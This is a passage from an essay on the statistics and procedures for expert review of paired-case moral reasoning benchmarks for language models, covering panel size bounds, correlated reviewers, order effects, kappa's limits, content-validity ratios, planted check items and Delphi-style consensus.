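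Someone has to decide which parameters are relevant to each question. The day of the week makes no difference to most lies, but it matters if someone has promised to repay a loan by Monday. A benchmark with 100 questions and ten parameters in each would need 1,000 such judgments, not counting how the parameters interact. The roadmap also describes moral variation between cultures as a problem that no clever test can solve, and suggests that evaluations may have to be specific to a culture. A parameter approved for one culture would then need a new review for another.

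### What the published reports leave out

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found 27 that assess the quality of models' moral reasoning. Nearly all of these rely on people to do it, usually experts or crowdworkers, so readers need to know how well those people agreed and what they agreed on.

Three of the published agreement figures in the table are close to 0.75, but they measure different things. MoReBench's 0.75 measures agreement on whether a response met a criterion, and Machidon and colleagues' 0.755 measures agreement on which label an item deserves. The 0.734 in *Discerning What Matters* is the average share of lay judges who sided with the majority when choosing between two answers. Unlike the other two, it is not corrected for chance. With eight or nine judges per comparison, random choices would average about 0.64, so 0.734 is a modest level of agreement. None of the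 three figures estimates how often two ethicists would agree that a varied feature is irrelevant.

Reports usually describe the reviewers' credentials, and often their gender, age and country, but give less information about the moral theories the reviewers accept. Chiu and colleagues give their experts' average age, but do not say in their description of the panel how many were consequentialists. For judging irrelevance, reviewers' theories matter more than their age, because reviewers who share a theory may all overlook the same objection.

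Builders also tend to publish final judgments without the disagreements that preceded them. Readers can't tell from an edited list of criteria, a majority label or a hand-picked best answer whether the reviewers agreed at once or argued at length. Machidon and colleagues are an exception. They report how far individual annotators' reasons overlapped and acknowledge that a majority label can hide a minority's reasons. In a paired case, the minority's reason may be the decisive one.

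Another gap in reporting is which items the reviewers rejected. If reviewers approve all 200 pairs they are shown, the pairs may be excellent, or the reviewers may have approved anything that looked plausible. If a report listed any rejected pairs and the reasons, readers could better tell which. *Discerning What Matters* does report that its expert kept 12 of 30 scenarios, but the task was to choose the best ones. The expert may have found the other 18 acceptable, or may have had doubts about some of the 12.

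## How panel size, make-up and procedure affect a verdict

Benchmark builders often rely on two or three reviewers per item. When all of them approve a paired case, the builder does not know how many other ethicists would have objected. With a few assumptions, the builder can calculate how large a share of objectors the approval rules out. Similar calculations can help the builder choose reviewers and decide how to collect their answers.

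### Unanimous approval by a small panel

Suppose a builder draws *n* ethicists at random from the whole profession, and each judges the family-shop pair without consulting the others. Let *d* be the share of all ethicists who would object to the pair. The chance that all *n* reviewers approve is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* were large, unanimous approval would be a fluke. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any value of *d* that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is

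*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The table gives this upper bound for several panel sizes. The last column shows how often a panel would unanimously approve a pair that one in five ethicists object to.

| Reviewers, all approving | Upper bound on share who would object | Chance of unanimous approval if 20% would object |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 64% |
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
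| 30 | 10% | 0.1% |

Two reviewers could approve an item even if three-quarters of the profession would object to it. To bring the upper bound on that share below 5%, a benchmark builder would need unanimous approval from 59 reviewers.

Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has had no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that they use the statistician Hanley's shortcut, the *rule of three*, which puts the upper bound at about 3/*n*. The rule is accurate when *n* is large but too rough for most review panels. For ten reviewers it gives 30% instead of 26%, and for two it gives an impossible 150%.

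The bound is the worst case consistent with the votes, and the true share may be far lower. After two ethicists have approved the pair with the red and green shop signs, nobody would believe that 78% of their colleagues might object. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people in this position should use everything they already know, and that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. A benchmark builder who treated 78% as a forecast would throw out every pair with only two reviewers, including the one with the shop signs.

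A simple way to use earlier knowledge is to count earlier approvals. If 18 ethicists had already approved a pair with blue and yellow signs, two more approvals for red and green would make 20, and the bound would fall to 14%. This is reasonable for colors, but it would be much less reasonable to count approvals of another family-business pair toward the family-shop pair, because ownership can matter in one case and not in another.

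### Reviewers with shared training

Few builders draw reviewers at random. Reviewers who studied under the same people may overlook the same things, so a second approval adds less than it would from a stranger. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a formula for this loss that Clemen and Winkler published in 1985. It applies most directly to numerical ratings. Averaging *n* independent ratings divides the variance of the error by *n*. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the variance falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of its value for one reviewer. The correlated panel is then as precise as a smaller panel of independent reviewers, whose size is

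*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This is the *effective panel size*. It assumes that all the reviewers are equally accurate and that every two of them are equally correlated.

| Reviewers | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 3.3. Using 2.7 in the earlier formula raises the upper bound for ten approvals from 26% to about 67%. This is only a rough guide, because effective panel size applies to averages, not unanimous votes.

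The formula needs the correlation between ethicists' errors, which is unknown and which nobody can measure without an answer key. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between experts' judgments, which would also be high if all the experts were right. The average was 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, and the figures in medicine were 0.76 to 0.79.

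Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had something close to an answer key, the majority view of 100 people. Kohli compared it with the answers of nine language models from seven developers on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The models are no longer current and the task was not a moral one, but the result suggests that builders who have several models approve their pairs should not treat a unanimous vote as near proof.

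### Choosing reviewers who differ

A low correlation between reviewers is not valuable in itself, because random noise in their judgments also lowers it in Broomell and Budescu's model. A reviewer who ticks boxes at random would be uncorrelated with the rest of the panel but useless. A builder needs careful reviewers who look for different things.

Such a panel can do better even if its members are individually worse. In a model by Hogarth, which Broomell and Budescu also describe, the accuracy of a panel's average rating (its correlation with the truth) is a typical member's accuracy multiplied by the square root of the effective panel size. Three reviewers with an accuracy of 0.50, whose ratings correlate with each other at *r* = 0.5, have an effective size of 1.5, and their average has an accuracy of 0.61. Three weaker reviewers, with an accuracy of 0.45 but *r* = 0.2, have an effective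 size of 2.1, and their average has an accuracy of 0.66.

This is the best argument for choosing reviewers who hold different moral theories. If a third of ethicists were consequentialists, a third Kantians and a third virtue ethicists, a random panel of three would include all three schools only 22% of the time. A panel of three Kantians might well approve the family-shop pair without anyone mentioning that the family would feel the loss more. Picking one reviewer from each school makes such an omission less likely.

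The gain depends on whether ethicists from different schools make their mistakes on different pairs. That is plausible, but a reviewer's theory only loosely predicts their verdicts. Some consequentialists, for example, would not push the man in Footbridge. A panel chosen for its members' theories is also no longer a random sample, so the builder can't use its unanimous approval to support the upper bounds calculated above. I would still choose the mixed panel for a small review, because the bound with three reviewers is 63% and losing it matters little.

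### Why a larger panel does not remove a shared bias

Voting helps when reviewers err in different directions, but more votes make the result worse when the order of the cases pushes all the reviewers the same way. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second experiment, 26% of ethics specialists gave both trolley cases the same score when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. The table shows how often a majority would approve the pair if a builder counted equal scores as approval, reviewers voted independently at exactly these rates, and everyone on the panel saw the cases in the same order.

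| Panel size | Switch first | Switch second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 56% | 30 points |
| 3 | 17% | 59% | 42 points |
| 7 | 8% | 63% | 55 points |
| 51 | Under 1% | 81% | Over 80 points |

The verdict of a panel of 51 would depend almost entirely on which case the builder printed first, even though a panel that size would look authoritative. The exact figures are uncertain because the underlying rates come from only 99 specialists, but larger panels will amplify any order effect that moves the rate at which individual ethicists give an answer from one side of 50% to the other.

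Varying the order within the panel reduces the effect of order. Each reviewer is still as biased, but their biases partly cancel. If four of seven reviewers see Switch first and three see it second, a majority approves the pair 26% of the time. If three see it first and four see it second, a majority approves it 35% of the time. The difference is 9 percentage points, compared with 55 when the order isn't varied.

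Varying the order also lets a builder test whether it affects reviewers' verdicts. With three reviewers for each of 200 pairs, the builder gets 600 judgments, about 300 in each order. If reviewers approve around 90% of pairs, the builder could detect a difference in approval rates of roughly five points. Order may matter less when reviewers see both versions side by side, but randomising it is still worthwhile because it is easy to do on an electronic form.

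### Kappa when reviewers approve nearly everything

Builders who report agreement between reviewers often use kappa. If *P*ₒ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Suppose two ethicists each review the same 100 pairs, with these results:

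| | Second ethicist approves | Second ethicist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First ethicist approves | 91 | 4 |
| First ethicist rejects | 4 | 1 |

Two reviewers agree on 92 of 100 pairs, and each approves 95. If each had approved pairs at random at that rate, they would on average have both approved 90.25% and both rejected 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If they had instead both approved 46 pairs, both rejected 46 and split on eight, they would still have agreed on 92, but kappa would have been 0.84.

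Kappa can even be negative when raters agree on most items. In an example from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), two raters both say "yes" to 90 of 100 items and disagree on the other ten, with each rater alone saying "yes" to five. Their kappa is −0.05. Variants of kappa for larger panels have the same weakness, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*.

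Kappa is also unstable when rejections are this rare. It would have dropped from 0.16 to −0.05 if the two ethicists had split on the one pair they both rejected, and risen to 0.33 if they had both rejected one of the pairs they split on. A single judgment can change kappa too much for a builder to draw conclusions from it.

Still, the low kappa does reflect something real. Each ethicist rejected five pairs, and they had only one of those in common. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, recommend reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings. Here, if one ethicist approves a pair, there is a 96% chance that the other does too:

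2 × 91 / (2 × 91 + 4 + 4) = 0.96.

If one rejects a pair, the chance that the other also rejects it is only 20%:

2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 4 + 4) = 0.20.

For a builder, the 20% is more worrying than the 96% is reassuring, because a builder who hired only the first ethicist would delete five pairs and keep four others that the second ethicist thought were flawed.

Statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa that stay close to the raw agreement when one answer dominates. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the *B-statistic*, which Bangdiwala devised. For the two ethicists, it is 0.92, and another replacement, Gwet's AC1, is 0.91. These figures are less alarming, but they don't show the disagreement over rejections. Both measures are about 0.89 in Shankar and Bangdiwala's example, where the raters never say "no" to the same item. For sign-offs, the table of four counts is the most useful thing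 to publish, because readers can calculate any measure they like from it.

### Expert approval of test items in other fields

People who write questionnaires in nursing, education and psychology have long asked experts to approve each question. The experts are checking *content validity*, which means that the questions cover what the test is supposed to measure. Two measures of it are common.

For the first, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, each expert marks an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If *N* experts take part and *nₑ* of them choose "essential", the *content validity ratio* is

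(*nₑ* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

Lawshe's content validity ratio runs from −1, when nobody chooses "essential", to +1, when everybody does, with 0 meaning that exactly half do. An item stays in the test if its ratio is higher than coin-flipping would plausibly produce. Lawshe never explained how his colleague calculated the cut-offs for this rule. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, reconstructed the method, calculated exact values and found that a revised table from 2012 had set the cut-offs too low.

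| Panel size | "Essential" votes needed | Share of panel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 7 | 88% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 13 | 10 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.30 |

The table starts at five reviewers because smaller panels cannot meet the 5% limit, even when they are unanimous. Four people flipping coins would all get heads 6% of the time, and three would do so 12.5% of the time. Benchmark builders typically use two or three reviewers, who could never approve an item by this standard.

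The second measure, the *content validity index*, is simpler. Experts use a four-point scale to rate how relevant an item is to what the questionnaire measures, and the item's index is the share who choose one of the top two points. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) defends the index as easy to calculate and understand, but acknowledges that it does not adjust for chance agreement and proposes converting it to a modified kappa. An ethicist could give the family-shop pair the top rating as a test of moral consistency without judging whether ownership matters morally.

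Researchers sometimes apply both measures to the same items. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale*, which adapts a questionnaire for medical students, used ten experts and required a ratio of at least 0.62 and an index of at least 0.78. An item approved by eight of the ten experts would pass on the index (0.80) but fail on the ratio (0.60). The ratio was therefore the stricter test, requiring at least nine approvals.

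A builder could adapt either measure by replacing "essential" or "relevant" with "the varied feature should not change the answer". But the cut-offs would not transfer well, because a careless reviewer is more likely to approve almost everything than to flip a coin. If ten reviewers each approved 90% of pairs without reading them, a given pair would have a 74% chance of getting at least nine approvals, which would meet Lawshe's standard.

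More seriously, the required majority shrinks as the panel grows. With 40 experts, an item passes even if 14 vote against it. That may be acceptable for a questionnaire, where a question that a third of experts find merely useful does little harm. But if 14 of 40 ethicists think a varied feature matters on a moral benchmark, the builder has good reason to doubt that a changed verdict is a mistake.

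### Counting votes and collecting objections

One sound reason is enough to show that a feature matters, but a majority vote can override it. Suppose a pair contains a real moral difference that 30% of ethicists would notice. The table shows how often a panel of independent reviewers would detect that difference under two rules.

| Panel size | A majority must object | One objection is enough |
|---|---|---|
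| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 66% |
| 7 | 13% | 92% |

Under majority rule, adding reviewers makes the panel worse at finding subtle differences. If any single objection counts, adding reviewers makes it much better.

However, some objections are mistaken. If each reviewer independently objected to 5% of good pairs, a panel of seven would raise at least one objection to about 30% of them. A builder who deleted every such pair would lose a large part of the benchmark, perhaps including its most interesting items. Builders should therefore take a closer look at a pair that draws an objection, and for that they need the reviewer's written reason. A builder can assess a concern such as "The chain may discipline the cashier", or edit the scenario to remove it, but can't do either with a bare "no".

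Asking reviewers for reasons will probably not make their verdicts more consistent. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second experiment, instructions to reflect did not measurably reduce the order effect, though they did make equal scores less common. Reviewers required to look for relevant differences will probably find more of them and approve fewer pairs.

### Planted pairs

A builder who sees 200 approvals in a row cannot tell whether the pairs are good or the reviewer is inattentive. One check is to hide among them some pairs that differ in a feature that plainly matters. For example, a pair might ask how much blame a customer deserves, when the customer notices the extra $20 in one version but not in the other. A reviewer who approves this pair has not read it carefully or has misunderstood the task.

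The formula for unanimous panels also gives the number of planted pairs a builder needs. If a reviewer rejects all ten planted pairs, the 95% upper bound on the share of such pairs they would miss is 26%. With 30 pairs, it is 10%. The bound applies only to differences as obvious as the planted ones. A reviewer who never misses a change in what the customer knows could still overlook the cashier's liability for a shortfall. Builders could make the check harder by also planting pairs in which earlier reviewers found a subtle difference that everyone accepted once it was pointed out.

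Published agreement figures should exclude planted pairs. If the two ethicists who reviewed 100 pairs had also seen 20 planted ones and both rejected all of them, their kappa would have risen from 0.16 for the original 100 to 0.80 for all 120, even though their verdicts on the real pairs were the same.

### Private ratings, discussion and Delphi rounds

Reviewers who talk before they vote can correct one another's misreadings, but their judgments also become more alike. Broomell and Budescu quote a 1986 paper by Morris that lists open discussion, shared training and shared information among the causes of overlap between experts' judgments. If discussion raised the correlation between five reviewers' errors from 0.3 to 0.6, their effective number would fall from 2.3 to 1.5. Discussion might still be worthwhile if it made each reviewer more accurate, which the formula for effective number does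 not take into account.

A benchmark builder can collect private ratings from the ethicists, have them discuss the items, and then collect ratings again. The first ratings show how often ethicists disagree when working alone, and the second show which disagreements remain after discussion. A builder who keeps only the second set cannot tell how often the ethicists first disagreed.

*Delphi* studies formalise this sequence. Experts answer privately, a coordinator sends them all an anonymous summary, and they answer again, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior reviewer to disagree with a famous one. The method is common in medicine. For example, *Development of a survey form through Delphi study about adverse events* plans a panel of 13 experts on a type of acupuncture needle and takes its threshold of ten votes from Ayre and Scally's table.

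Experts may agree more in the last round than in the first because they heard a good argument or because they saw that they were outnumbered. A benchmark builder can partly separate these explanations by circulating the reviewers' reasons without the vote counts. A reviewer who then changes their mind is more likely to have been persuaded by the reasons. Whether this would improve ethicists' sign-offs is an open question.

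### The case against forced consensus

Some projects require reviewers to agree on one answer, or choose one for them. *Development of the global climate crisis risk perception scale (GCCRP-S)* reports that when experts disagreed about items for a questionnaire on climate risk, the research team re-evaluated the items in consensus discussions. The project had chosen its experts for their conceptual diversity, which makes unusual objections more likely. But if the people who wrote the items also decide which objections to accept, they are judging their own work.

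Consensus is useful because some disagreements come from misreading, and a short conversation will end them. If one reviewer mistakenly thought the customer had not noticed the extra money, nobody gains by recording a dissent. Consensus also helps because a builder must eventually either include a pair or leave it out.

That decision does not require the reviewers to agree, though. If a pair still has a reasoned objection after discussion, the builder can leave it out or include it and mark it as disputed. Pressing for agreement hides the difference between a pair that seven ethicists approved immediately and one that four approved and three gave up opposing. Researchers who use the benchmark would want to treat these pairs differently, for instance by checking whether a model's apparent inconsistencies are concentrated in the disputed ones.

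Pressure to agree also falls mainly on the minority, who may be the only reviewers to have noticed a relevant difference. If a lone dissenter points one out, the others should have to explain why it does not matter instead of relying on their numbers.
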